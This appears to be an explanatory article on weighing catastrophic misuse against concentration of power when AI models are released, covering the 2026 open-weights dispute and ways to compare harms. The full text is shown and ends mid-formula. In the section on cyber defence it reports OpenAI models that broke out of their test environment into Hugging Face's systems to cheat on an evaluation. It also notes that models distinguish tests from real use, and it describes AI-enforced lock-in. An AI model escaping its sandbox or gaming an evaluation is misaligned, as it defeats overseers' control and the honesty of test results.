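# Weighing misuse harms against power concentration in AI release decisions

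## Release options and the two harms

A release decision determines who may use an artificial intelligence (AI) model, in what form and when. One option is to keep the model inside the company that built it. Release decisions for most software are commercial, but those for the most powerful AI models also affect public safety and the distribution of power. A model that helps a hospital defend its network may also help a criminal attack it, and whoever controls the model gains an advantage over everyone who lacks it.

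A model that is very good at finding software flaws can help attackers break into systems, or help defenders repair the flaws first. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that Anthropic's Mythos model took 31 minutes in the company's testing to write attack code for an already disclosed flaw in Windows. The developer of such a model can keep it internal, share it with selected users, sell guarded access to the public, or publish the weights, the numerical parameters that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. Releasing the model can help people cause mass harm, while withholding it can leave great power with the few who hold it. Developers, governments and researchers disagree about which danger is greater, and it is unclear whether the two can be compared on one scale.

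### The four options

| Option | Who can use the model | Who can monitor use | What the developer can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The company's staff | The company, and any outsiders it admits | Nearly everything, unless someone steals the weights |
| Selected users | Organisations the developer has vetted | The developer, if it hosts the model | Future access, but not what users have already learned or built |
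| Guarded public access | Anyone who can pay and whom the developer accepts | The developer | Access, safeguards and the version on offer |
| Open weights | Anyone with the hardware | Nobody centrally | Almost nothing |

A company that keeps a model internal can still use it for research, including research on the next model, while the public knows little about it. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that staff at the two leading American developers doubt whether their newest models can be released safely. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects companies to keep more models internal, because a public release takes legal work, new safeguards and new interfaces, which slow a company racing to build a successor. This would widen the capability gap, the difference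 in ability between the best model a few people hold and the best model others can use.

A developer can also use two options at once. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model under two names. Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology; organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Axios reported that OpenAI likewise reserves unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models for vetted researchers and partners. In staged access, a developer starts with selected users and admits more as evidence or defences improve.

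Guarded public access keeps the model on the developer's servers, and users send it requests. The host can monitor those requests, limit their rate and block a user at any time (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Release*). It can also revise its safeguards after launch. Anthropic did this with Fable 5, reducing the number of blocked biology requests by about 85% because too many of the blocks were false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

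The monitoring that helps restrain bomb-makers also exposes people who organise protests. Drawing on work with dissidents at the Human Rights Foundation, Gladstein (2026) objects in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* that a provider can read an activist's plans and that a government can ask the provider for them.

Open weights let people run a model without its provider. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. When outside testers found that an update of GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It had no such remedy for gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the weights and users were downloading them more than three million times a month. Users can also switch off any filter that comes with the weights and retrain the model to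 remove its refusals. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which stops many casual users but not determined ones.

Not everyone can use a model whose weights are public, so Solaiman and colleagues distinguish release from access. To run Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, a user needed at least eight high-end processors, which cost $200,000 or more. A ministry can easily afford that, but a volunteer who maintains free software usually cannot. Renting machines or using smaller models lowers the cost.

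### Catastrophic misuse and marginal risk

Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of a model to cause mass death or very large damage. For example, a small group might use a model to help it develop and spread a dangerous pathogen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. That finding justifies caution, but it does not establish how large the danger is.

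The danger that matters for a release decision is marginal risk, the increase over what existing models and other tools already make possible. Releasing a model adds little risk if an equally capable one is already free to download, but it may add a great deal if only the new model can guide a novice past the hardest step.

Bengio and colleagues point out a known weakness of the measure, which is that small increases add up. If each of ten successive releases raises the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack by a tenth, no single release looks alarming, but after the tenth the chance is about 2.6 times what it was at the start. Because each release becomes part of the baseline for judging the next, a developer can truthfully report a low marginal risk every time while the total risk climbs.

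### Power concentration and lock-in

Power is concentrated when a few people, firms or governments can make important decisions without effective checks. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* illustrates this with an invented company whose AI systems provide a government council's advice, data and security. The council still meets and votes, but the company's executives decide what its members see and eventually steer every major decision.

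People use the same phrase for at least three different situations, and the evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

- **Market power.** Three providers account for roughly 88% of the AI services that American enterprises buy through programming interfaces, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), whose author works at the AI company Reflection. Such firms may overcharge customers or cut them off. Courts, regulators and rivals can still act against them.
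- **A coup within one country.** A small group takes over a government, for instance by commanding automated military forces. Other countries remain outside its control.
- **Permanent world domination.** *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes an extreme in which a single country, company or person holds almost all global power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives one route: the first actor to build superintelligence uses it to stop all other AI programmes by force.

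Arguments can easily shift between these levels. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, puts "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits" into a single category, and one expert's comment on it cites the ten largest companies' share of the S&P 500. That figure is relevant to market concentration but has almost no relevance to coups. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, combines two levels in one sentence of *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), written as many technology companies were signing an open letter supporting open weights. His primary concern there is that authoritarian governments could gain permanent military superiority or deeply repress their own people, though a government can repress its people without military superiority over other countries.

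The levels are connected. The economist Luigi Zingales argued in 2017 that market power gives a firm both the means and the motive to seek political power, a loop that *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the AI supply chain, also discusses. But each step needs its own evidence. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues, anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. The levels are also far apart. By Hadshar's figures, no company today earns even 1% of world output, and a successful coup in the most powerful state would still leave many important decisions to others.

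The level at which power is concentrated matters for release decisions because a remedy at one level may do little at another. A published model that trails the best by a year can give customers an alternative to a costly contract, but it may be of little use against a government that holds a far stronger model.

Lock-in is an arrangement of power or values that becomes extremely hard to reverse, such as a dictatorship that could outlast every challenger. Hadshar gives reasons why AI might make such a dictatorship possible. Strikes and uprisings lose their force if machines do the work and the fighting. AI systems could go on enforcing a dictator's wishes after the dictator's death. A single world power would have no foreign rival to bring it down. These reasons are conjecture about systems that nobody has built, and they depend on very extensive automation. Releasing open weights is also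 irreversible, because nobody can recall the files, but society may still adapt by repairing software or improving its defences against disease.

### Where the trade-off holds and where it fails

The usual argument for a trade-off is that wider access gives the model to more people, including some who want to do harm, but also narrows the capability gap, so that rivals, journalists, courts and citizens depend less on the few. Narrower access does the reverse. Hadshar concedes that the risk from biological weapons would be much lower if only one actor had the dangerous capabilities. Whittlestone and Ovadya weighed "malicious use vs. concentration of power" as early as 2019, in a passage on publishing AI research that *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) quotes.

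But the pattern is only a tendency, and it depends on who gains most from a release. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives a simple model of this. Suppose a group barred from an AI model finds an adequate substitute at a rate of λ per year. The chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). If the AI model's usefulness to the group is q, immediate release adds q × e^(−λt) to the group's expected capability at that date. Release therefore adds least to the capability of groups that would soon have found a substitute anyway.

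This often favours release, since a spy agency can steal a model or build its own while a small hospital waits. But it can also weigh against release. In one of Commey's examples, well-resourced adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to them as to defenders. After a year, release has added 0.68 units of capability to the adversaries and 0.61 to the defenders. These numbers are illustrative, but a state with large data centres, files on its citizens and a trained security service may get much more out of a free model than its opponents do. Publishing the weights would then increase both harms, by strengthening an already powerful government and by equipping small-time attackers.

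If that state already has an equivalent model, withholding this one does not deprive the state of the capability, and it may leave defenders without a tool they need. On Commey's account, withholding is then justified only if the misuse by others that it prevents, together with any irreversible losses, outweighs the benefits that defenders and other users lose.

Withholding a model can also fail to prevent misuse, because its holders may misuse it themselves. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats massive power concentration as a crucial factor in catastrophic misuse. If a regime used its exclusive model for mass killing, that would be both misuse and a harm of power concentration, and any total of the two harms would have to count those deaths only once.

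Other measures reduce both dangers without changing how open the release is. The clearest example is an outside audit before release. Bengio and colleagues note that auditors with full access can find vulnerabilities before a model spreads, which makes misuse harder. Hadshar recommends alignment audits, which examine a model's goals, because they make it harder for an insider to give a model secret loyalties. One team with enough access and time could look for both vulnerabilities and secret loyalties. Protecting the weights from theft and tampering also keeps criminals from stripping the safeguards off a stolen copy and hinders an insider who wants to alter the original. Neither measure is a guarantee. An audit can miss a dangerous ability because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and it does little to constrain a company that may ignore the findings.

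### What a common scale would have to do

A common scale would have to rank the developer's four options for the flaw-finding model, including mixed plans such as a period of vetted access followed by publication. It would also have to set how bad one harm is relative to the other, which no test of the model can determine. Suppose that publishing the weights adds one chance in 1,000 of an attack that kills a million people, and makes a locked-in dictatorship less likely. If the dictatorship counts as ten times as bad as the attack, publication has to lower the chance of dictatorship by one in 10,000 to offset the added risk of attack. If the two count as equally bad, it has to lower that chance by one in 1,000.

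The scale should also show which facts would change the ranking. Commey's model is a partial example. For each policy, it adds up benefits minus expected harm over time, gives later years less weight, and subtracts a one-time loss for irreversible effects. It compares hosted or gated access, early access for chosen defenders followed by publication, open weights with default safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. It leaves out purely internal use. With its starting values, the model ranks early access for defenders narrowly ahead of safeguarded open weights, followed by hosted or gated access and then minimally restricted weights.

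Those values are assumptions, so Commey reran the comparison with 2,048 combinations of inputs, and each of the four policies was best in some of them. Hosted or gated access was best in 2.5% of the combinations where opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% of those where it was in the highest. Its share fell from 25.8% to 12.7% as the assumed loss from a failure of central control rose from the bottom quarter of its range to the top. That loss covers political capture of the provider as well as break-ins and service failures. The starting values set it at zero, so accepting the initial ranking means accepting that central control carries no one-time loss of this kind. The shares are not probabilities, and they shift considerably when the ranges widen or narrow. The model also takes the social cost of a catastrophe as an input, so it does not justify any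 particular weighting of mass death against lost self-government.

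## What each side weighed in the 2026 dispute over open weights

In July 2026 a powerful Chinese model set off a dispute in Washington over open weights. Technology companies argued that restrictions would leave AI in too few hands. Dario Amodei of Anthropic replied that he did not want a ban, but doubted that open weights necessarily help defenders more than attackers. In November two House committee chairmen also complained that American firms were coming to depend on Chinese suppliers.

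### From Kimi K3 to the House report

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, unveiled its model Kimi K3 on July 16 and promised to publish the weights on July 27. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites three independent rankings that placed K3 first, second and third, although Moonshot said the model still trailed the best proprietary ones. K3 was also far cheaper than its American rivals.

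Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that some US officials were reviving plans to keep American companies off Chinese open models. In 2025 officials had considered putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, which would bar American access without a licence, and making American hosts of Chinese models liable for security breaches. Colleagues who feared stifling innovation blocked those plans, but some of those colleagues had since left. Later that week Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model by distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) noted that he defended ordinary distillation and open development, while the Treasury secretary threatened sanctions.

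The industry letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), came out on July 24. It had 25 signatories at first and 235 by August 2, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend, but Anthropic did not. On July 27, Moonshot published K3's weights and Anthropic published Amodei's reply.

The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises New York Times reporting that administration officials had discussed sanctions and banning American cloud companies from doing business with the Chinese developers. After the industry protested, the administration backed off and turned to making American models more competitive.

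On November 20 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report by its chairman, Andrew Garbarino, and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China. The chairmen compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen argue that a model is harder to trace because companies adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. They also warn that Chinese developers have begun to tighten their licences and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. Companies would still have the weights they had already downloaded, so Beijing's leverage would lie mainly in later versions.

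Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports 12 recommendations from the chairmen, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and building an American open-weight alternative. The chairmen thus object to Chinese control over the models but want American developers to release more open weights.

### The signatories' case

The signatories argue that open weights spread the gains from AI and give customers control. A university or small firm can build on an advanced model without training one or paying top prices for every task. It can also keep its data, adapt the model and avoid getting stuck with one supplier. They say the resulting competition keeps the gains "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands".

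The concentration of power in that passage is mostly commercial. The signatories write about prices, suppliers and "sovereignty", meaning an organisation's or country's control over its own technology. They do not mention coups, surveillance or repression, or make a more political case such as Gladstein's argument that dissidents need models no provider can monitor. Their evidence therefore concerns market power and does little to show whether open weights would prevent a dictatorship.

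They also argue that closed models create "single points of failure": someone can breach or misuse such a model, or it can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. That is a fair reason to want several independent models but a weaker reason to want open ones, because thousands of companies may build on the same published model and inherit the same flaw. The House chairmen describe this problem when they warn about renamed copies that carry the original's training into other products.

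The signatories also argue that broad access helps defenders. They say that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that many teams working on an open model will find and fix more weaknesses. They acknowledge that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse, but conclude that prohibition is the wrong response.

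That conclusion leaves much undecided, since a government could reject prohibition and still require a test or a delay before publication. The signatories oppose "premature" restrictions without saying when a restriction would be timely, and they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Waiting for demonstrated harm may be sensible for a product that a company can withdraw, but once harm from open weights had been demonstrated, it would be too late to withhold them.

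### Amodei's case

Amodei's first concern is the dominance of authoritarian states, and he thinks this danger does not depend on whether their models have open weights. He suggests that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry.

His second concern is misuse for cyber or biological attacks, together with the risk that models themselves pursue the wrong goals. For these risks, he thinks open-weight models may be more dangerous than closed ones because developers lose control of them. But he denies that Anthropic has ever sought a ban on open weights, and he calls models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argues that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop attackers, since few attackers are legitimate American businesses.

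He also proposes that the United States keep advanced chips from China, which he says cannot overtake it without them, and crack down on large-scale distillation. He would require safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He says the testing would have to be global to work, and he thinks China might agree because biological weapons threaten it too.

Amodei accepts much of the letter. He agrees that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". He rejects its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and necessarily help defenders more than attackers. He does not address the point about single points of failure, and neither of his two fears is about American AI companies holding power. The two sides therefore mean different things by concentrated power, with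 the signatories worried about a few suppliers at home and Amodei about a hostile government abroad.

His call for testing also leaves out which result should stop a release. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests that governments could make access to their markets conditional on passing the tests. This would give commercial developers a strong reason to comply, but it would not stop a criminal from downloading a model that had failed.

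### The claims side by side

The table lists the main harms named in the letter, in Amodei's reply and in the chairmen's foreword to the House report.

| Source of the claim | Harm named | Who suffers it | Probability given | Size given | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | A few closed providers control advanced AI | Customers, start-ups, the wider economy | None | None | The history of open-source software |
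| Signatories | Undetected failure or breach of a closed model | Not stated | None | None | None |
| Signatories | Loss of control over published weights | Not stated | None | None | None |
| Amodei | Dominance by an authoritarian state | Rival countries and the regime's own people | None | Permanent military superiority, deep repression | A speech by the US vice-president and a US intelligence assessment |
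| Amodei | Cyber or biological attack | Not stated | None | A pandemic, in the case of biology | The time that mass vaccination takes |
| House chairmen | Dependence on Chinese models | American companies and public services | None | Billions of dollars, by analogy | Huawei and ZTE; use by American companies |
| House chairmen | Cyberattacks using Chinese open models | Banks and other organisations | None | None | A developer's test and breaches at South Korean banks |

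The probability column is empty. The only monetary figure is for replacing telephone equipment, which measures the cost of changing suppliers and doesn't measure how bad a loss of self-government would be. No one estimates how much a release would change the chance of any harm, which is the figure needed to decide whether to release a model.

No party says how much weight to give misuse relative to concentrated power. The signatories would not need to if they were right about defenders, because publishing the weights would then reduce both harms. If they are wrong, their letter offers no way to decide how much extra misuse the gain in competition is worth.

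Amodei's ranking also does not show how much of one danger he would accept to reduce the other. He does not say whether he fears one more because it is likelier, because it is worse, or both. The ranking has little bearing on whether to publish a given model. If publication leaves the chance of authoritarian dominance unchanged, as he believes, but doubles the chance of a biological attack, then the risk of an attack decides the matter, even though he fears it less.

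The House chairmen note that anyone can strip the safeguards from a Chinese open model for a few thousand dollars of computing. They still recommend building an American open model, which would be vulnerable to similar tampering. They evidently accept some added misuse in return for less dependence on China, but they do not say how much misuse they would accept.

### Whether defenders gain more in software

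The signatories' best evidence came from an attack in the same month. OpenAI models under test broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, to cheat on an evaluation. According to Uren, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the break-in with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the logs contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. The model helped it reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days, and no sensitive data left the company.

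The case shows that defenders sometimes need a model that will not refuse and that they can run themselves, but not that everyone else must have it too. Vetted access, like Anthropic's arrangement for Mythos, could have met part of the need if Hugging Face had obtained approval in time.

The letter's reasoning also depends on attackers already having comparable tools. The argument is circular if attackers would get those tools from the published weights.

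How long defenders have to prepare therefore matters a great deal. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, measured how far open models lag behind closed ones by matching them with the closed models that had performed about as well on the same hacking tasks. The best open models of mid-2026 trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. That lag gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to look for flaws before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. A company that installs fixes within weeks benefits from that time, but a hospital that updates its systems once a year may still be exposed when the open model arrives.

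K3 fell well short of the leading closed models. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a test in which models attacked a simulated company network in 32 steps. K3 completed 17 steps on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test on 41 browser flaws, K3 never managed to run code of its choice, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 flaws. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, and K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying.

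These results suggest that K3 added something, but not much, to what attackers could already download. They come from a small set of tests, and the simulated network had no active defenders. The reassurance did not last long. The House chairmen cite a September report by an American developer that the newest open model from Zhipu, the maker of GLM, could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier, an interval within the range AISI had measured.

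The chairmen also point to South Korea, where an attacker breached several large banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. This case and the Hugging Face case show that both criminals and defenders use open models, but they don't show how many attacks open models have caused or prevented overall. It remains unproven that access must favour either defenders or attackers, and the balance probably depends on how quickly the exposed organisations repair their systems.

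### Whether defenders gain more in biology

The letter's argument about defenders covers only cybersecurity, while Amodei's strongest objection is about biology. He fears that a capable model could help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a weapon. He argues that defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines.

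Defenses take longer to deploy in biology than in software. A developer can write a software fix once and send it to millions of machines within hours. A vaccine needs trials, factories and people to give the injections, so using AI to design it faster removes only part of the delay. Many teams examining an open model might discover that it gives dangerous advice, but finding this out would not recall the weights or protect anyone from infection.

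Attackers also face physical obstacles, since they must obtain materials, succeed in the laboratory and avoid killing themselves or getting caught. Amodei says only that sufficiently capable models "may" overcome such obstacles, and he cites no test showing that one has. Anthropic's researchers had earlier found that, within a year, its Claude models went from below world-class experts to comfortably above them on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. That result is evidence of useful knowledge, but it does not measure how much more often a novice would succeed, or how much the same knowledge would help people who make vaccines.

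If a model removes the main obstacles for attackers, the argument that open weights help defenders is much weaker in biology than in software, because the people at risk cannot install a fix. Amodei wants tests before release to determine whether a model does remove those obstacles. The British and American assessment of K3, which appeared four days before Moonshot published the weights, covered only hacking, not biology.

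### What the companies stood to gain

Nvidia makes the chips that run AI models, and it gains customers as more models spread. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) describes a similar interest at Replit, which builds its services on other companies' models. Replit's head of AI welcomed the pressure that Chinese models put on prices. Other signatories develop open models. DoorDash also signed. It is one of three companies whose use of Chinese models the House chairmen examined.

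Anthropic had the opposite interest. It sells access to closed models, and on June 1, six weeks before a cheaper rival appeared, it had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing. Amodei concedes that a ban would have protected American AI companies from competition but says this has never been his goal. His own proposals could help Anthropic too, since curbs on chips and distillation would slow its Chinese competitors. The chip curbs would also reduce Nvidia's sales. According to The Decoder's summary, the New York Times found that OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds. Such restrictions need not amount to a ban on open weights, so the report alone does not contradict Amodei's denial.

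OpenAI had reasons to take either side. It sells mostly closed models, and Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that it had warned policymakers about powerful open ones. It still signed the letter, and Forlini suggests it may have feared government control over which models companies can offer. Weeks earlier, the administration had effectively forced two of Anthropic's models off the market.

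These interests make a company's endorsement weak evidence for an argument, though they don't make the argument false. Companies' decisions about their own models may be more informative. In October, Meta, one of the letter's first signatories, released Muse Wonder but kept it closed. It was Meta's first model to rival the best from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Three days later, Meta published the weights of a different model, Muse Spark Open (Patience, 2026, *Patience on AI*).

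## Lives, money or the value of the future as a common unit

Neither side in the dispute over open weights said how much extra misuse it would accept to keep power more widely spread. One way to answer would be to measure a pandemic and a dictatorship in the same unit. Some literature exists on three such units: deaths (or lost years of healthy life), money, and the share of the future's value that an event destroys. The choice of unit can change which of the two harms ranks as worse.

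### Deaths

The harm from a pandemic is easy to express in deaths, but the harm from a dictatorship is harder because regimes differ enormously in how many people they kill. In *Death By Government*, the political scientist R. J. Rummel drew on more than 8,100 estimates covering 219 regimes and groups. He concluded that governments killed almost 170 million people outside combat between 1900 and 1987, against about 38.5 million who died in battle. Democracies accounted for about 1% of the killing.

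The totals are rough, and Rummel says the true figure could be near 360 million. He attributes almost 40 million deaths to the Soviet labour camps alone. Official Soviet records, which researchers could study only after 1991, list about 800,000 executions from 1921 to 1953, and historians disagree about how many deaths in camps and famines to add.

The worst regimes kill on the scale of a pandemic. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* notes that the Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years. In a country of 100 million, the same share would be 25 million people. But most dictatorships kill a far smaller share, so a count of deaths would rank nearly all of them, including those that ruled for generations, below a pandemic that killed 30 million.

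A count of deaths misses domination, the condition of people whose ruler can interfere with them at will, whether or not the ruler often does so. They may live to old age without being able to speak freely, choose their work or remove the government. A low death toll can even indicate a stronger regime, since a government that detects every plot early has few rebels to kill. A count of deaths would record no harm at all under the kind of regime the philosopher William MacAskill describes in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He expects that a dictator with very advanced AI could design later generations, digital or biological, to approve of the regime, and would then need neither terror nor surveillance.

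### Years of life, and how long a dictatorship lasts

Health researchers often count years of healthy life instead of deaths. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year with an illness counts as less. One could treat dictatorship the same way and subtract something from every year a person lives under it.

Suppose a pandemic kills 30 million people who would each have lived another 40 years. The loss is 1.2 billion person-years. Suppose also that a dictatorship rules a country of 100 million people for 50 years, so that people live 5 billion person-years under it. The two harms are equal if each year lived under the dictatorship loses 24% (1.2 ÷ 5) of its value. Anyone who thinks each year loses more than that should consider the dictatorship worse.

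The Global Burden of Disease study, an international effort to measure ill health, deducts about 0.15 for a year of mild depression and 0.40 for a year of moderate depression. The break-even loss lies between the two. But those weights come from surveys in which people compared states of health, and there is no weight for living without a vote or in fear of the police. An average would also hide large differences between people. A regime would cause an average loss of 0.24 if 5% of its subjects lost everything that made life worth living and the other 95% lost a fifth of it.

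The answer depends heavily on how long the dictatorship lasts. The table keeps the population at 100 million and leaves out anyone the regime kills.

| Length of rule | Regime that lasted about as long | Person-years under the regime | Loss per year that equals the pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | Khmer Rouge | 0.4 billion | 3.0 |
| 12 years | Nazi Germany | 1.2 billion | 1.0 |
| 50 years | | 5 billion | 0.24 |
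| 74 years | Soviet Union | 7.4 billion | 0.16 |
| 200 years | No totalitarian regime so far | 20 billion | 0.06 |
| 1,000 years | No totalitarian regime so far | 100 billion | 0.012 |

A loss of 1.0 would make a year under the regime worth no more than being dead. A dictatorship that lasts 12 years or less can therefore match the harm of this pandemic only by killing people or by making life at least as bad as death. If it lasts 1,000 years, even a slight loss per year is enough, so it hardly matters if people disagree about how bad an ordinary year under the regime is.

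Nobody knows in advance how long a regime will last, so its duration has to be estimated from its chance of falling each year. If that chance is a constant *h*, the regime lasts 1/*h* years on average, and the break-even loss is 12 × *h*. A 2% chance gives the original 50 years and a break-even loss of 0.24. If better surveillance cut the chance to 0.5%, the average would rise to 200 years and the break-even loss would fall to 0.06, even if daily life under the regime were no worse.

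80,000 Hours attributes the fall of past totalitarian regimes to foreign enemies, resistance at home and trouble over succession. The yearly chance of collapse can fall over time, because a regime can use its time in power to reduce all three threats. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity", where leaders who are secure for 10 years use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on.

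A simple calculation shows how sensitive the result is to the regime's chance of survival. Suppose the first 10 years are certain, each following term is twice as long as the last, and the regime has the same chance *p* of securing each one. Its average duration is 10 + 20*p* + 40*p*² and so on, which equals 10 ÷ (1 − 2*p*) years if *p* is below one half. A chance of 0.40 gives an average of 50 years, and 0.49 gives 500. At one half or more, the average is infinite. At 0.49, just over half of such regimes would still fall after their first decade. A few that last extremely long raise the average, so a historical record that contains none of them is poor evidence about it.

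It is uncertain whether any regime could keep winning those later terms. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, describes a possible method. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people do. In MacAskill's summary, a dominant power gives such a system the goal of enforcing a constitution and puts it in charge of the police and the army. It stores copies in several places so that no single attack can destroy them all. As the working versions learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goal.

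All of this assumes that someone can give an AI system a precise goal and preserve it, and that no rival power interferes. Holden Karnofsky had argued that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* he called his own discussion of the subject "pretty hand-wavy". Estimates of very long durations rest on this kind of reasoning, while the figures of 12 and 74 years rest on history.

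### Money

Governments already put a price on small changes in the risk of death. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 for a measure that lowers their own chance of dying this year by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and the measure would prevent one death on average. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life. Because it adds up what many people would pay to reduce small risks, it doesn't imply that anyone would accept $10 million in return for dying.

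American agencies value preventing one death at somewhat above $10 million. At $10 million each, 30 million deaths would cost $300 trillion, more than two years of world output. But people with less money pay less to avoid the same risk, so economists often use lower values for poorer countries. At $2 million each, the same number of deaths would cost $60 trillion.

Economists can estimate the income lost under the dictatorship. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu et al., 2019) estimates that a change to democracy raises a country's output per head by about 20% in the long run. If income under the dictatorship is $20,000 a head, democracy would add about $4,000 per person each year, or $400 billion for 100 million people. Over 50 years that is $20 trillion, ignoring the time the gain takes to build up and any growth in the economy. Even with the lower value for a life, the pandemic costs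 three times as much.

That result depends on ignoring almost everything people fear about dictatorship except slower growth. The 20% is also an average over past changes of government, and some authoritarian countries have grown very fast. A regime that ran its economy with AI might be richer than any democracy today, and its rule would then count as a gain in this calculation.

A rough estimate of the omission starts from $2 million for 40 years of life, which makes one year worth $50,000. The break-even loss of 0.24 is then $12,000 per person per year. Lost income accounts for $4,000 of that. For the harms to be equal, citizens would have to value freedom itself at the remaining $8,000 a year, which is two-fifths of their income. A survey could ask how much they would pay for freedom, but poor people cannot pay much, and people raised on the regime's propaganda might not offer anything.

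Economists also usually count future money for less than present money, which nearly removes lock-in from the calculation. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a loss of $400 billion a year comes to about $10 trillion in present value if it lasts 50 years and about $13 trillion if it lasts forever. A permanent dictatorship would so appear only about 30% worse than one that ended after 50 years. Commey's comparison of release policies also gives later years less weight, so the weights it uses affect how much lock-in can count.

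### The share of the future's value

Philosophers who study the far future use a unit that gives the most weight to permanence. They call an event an existential catastrophe if it destroys a large part of the value humanity's future would have had. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) measures that value by what the world would lose if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly.

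Extinction is only one way to lose the value of the future. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) adds the unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives but is stuck in a terrible form with little or no value. Greaves points out that observers just after a totalitarian takeover could not be sure that it was permanent. They would have to work with an expected loss. A takeover with a one-in-ten chance of lasting for ever would count for about a tenth of the permanent loss, plus any harm it did in the meantime.

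This unit allows a direct comparison between an engineered plague that kills everyone and a permanent world dictatorship, but it gives smaller disasters almost no weight. Suppose humanity could otherwise expect another million years with eight billion people alive at any time. The pandemic's 1.2 billion lost person-years are then about one part in seven million of the total. A one-in-a-million chance that the pandemic would end civilisation would count for nearly seven times as much as the 30 million deaths. Most misuse doesn't threaten civilisation as a whole, so it looks trivial in this unit, even when it would be among the worst crimes in history. A 50-year dictatorship in one country looks just as trivial if it has no lasting effects.

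Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) uses a hypothetical case to weigh extinction against a permanently less valuable future. In this case, small terrorist groups have acquired biological weapons that could kill everyone, and a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. The government would also lock in more authoritarian control and less diversity, making the future 5% less valuable at all later times. If V is the value of a future in which humanity survives without such a government, refusing the government gives an expected value of 0.99V and accepting it gives 0.95V. Accepting it would be better only if it reduced the future's value by less than 1%.

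The general formula for the change in expected value is

(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b).

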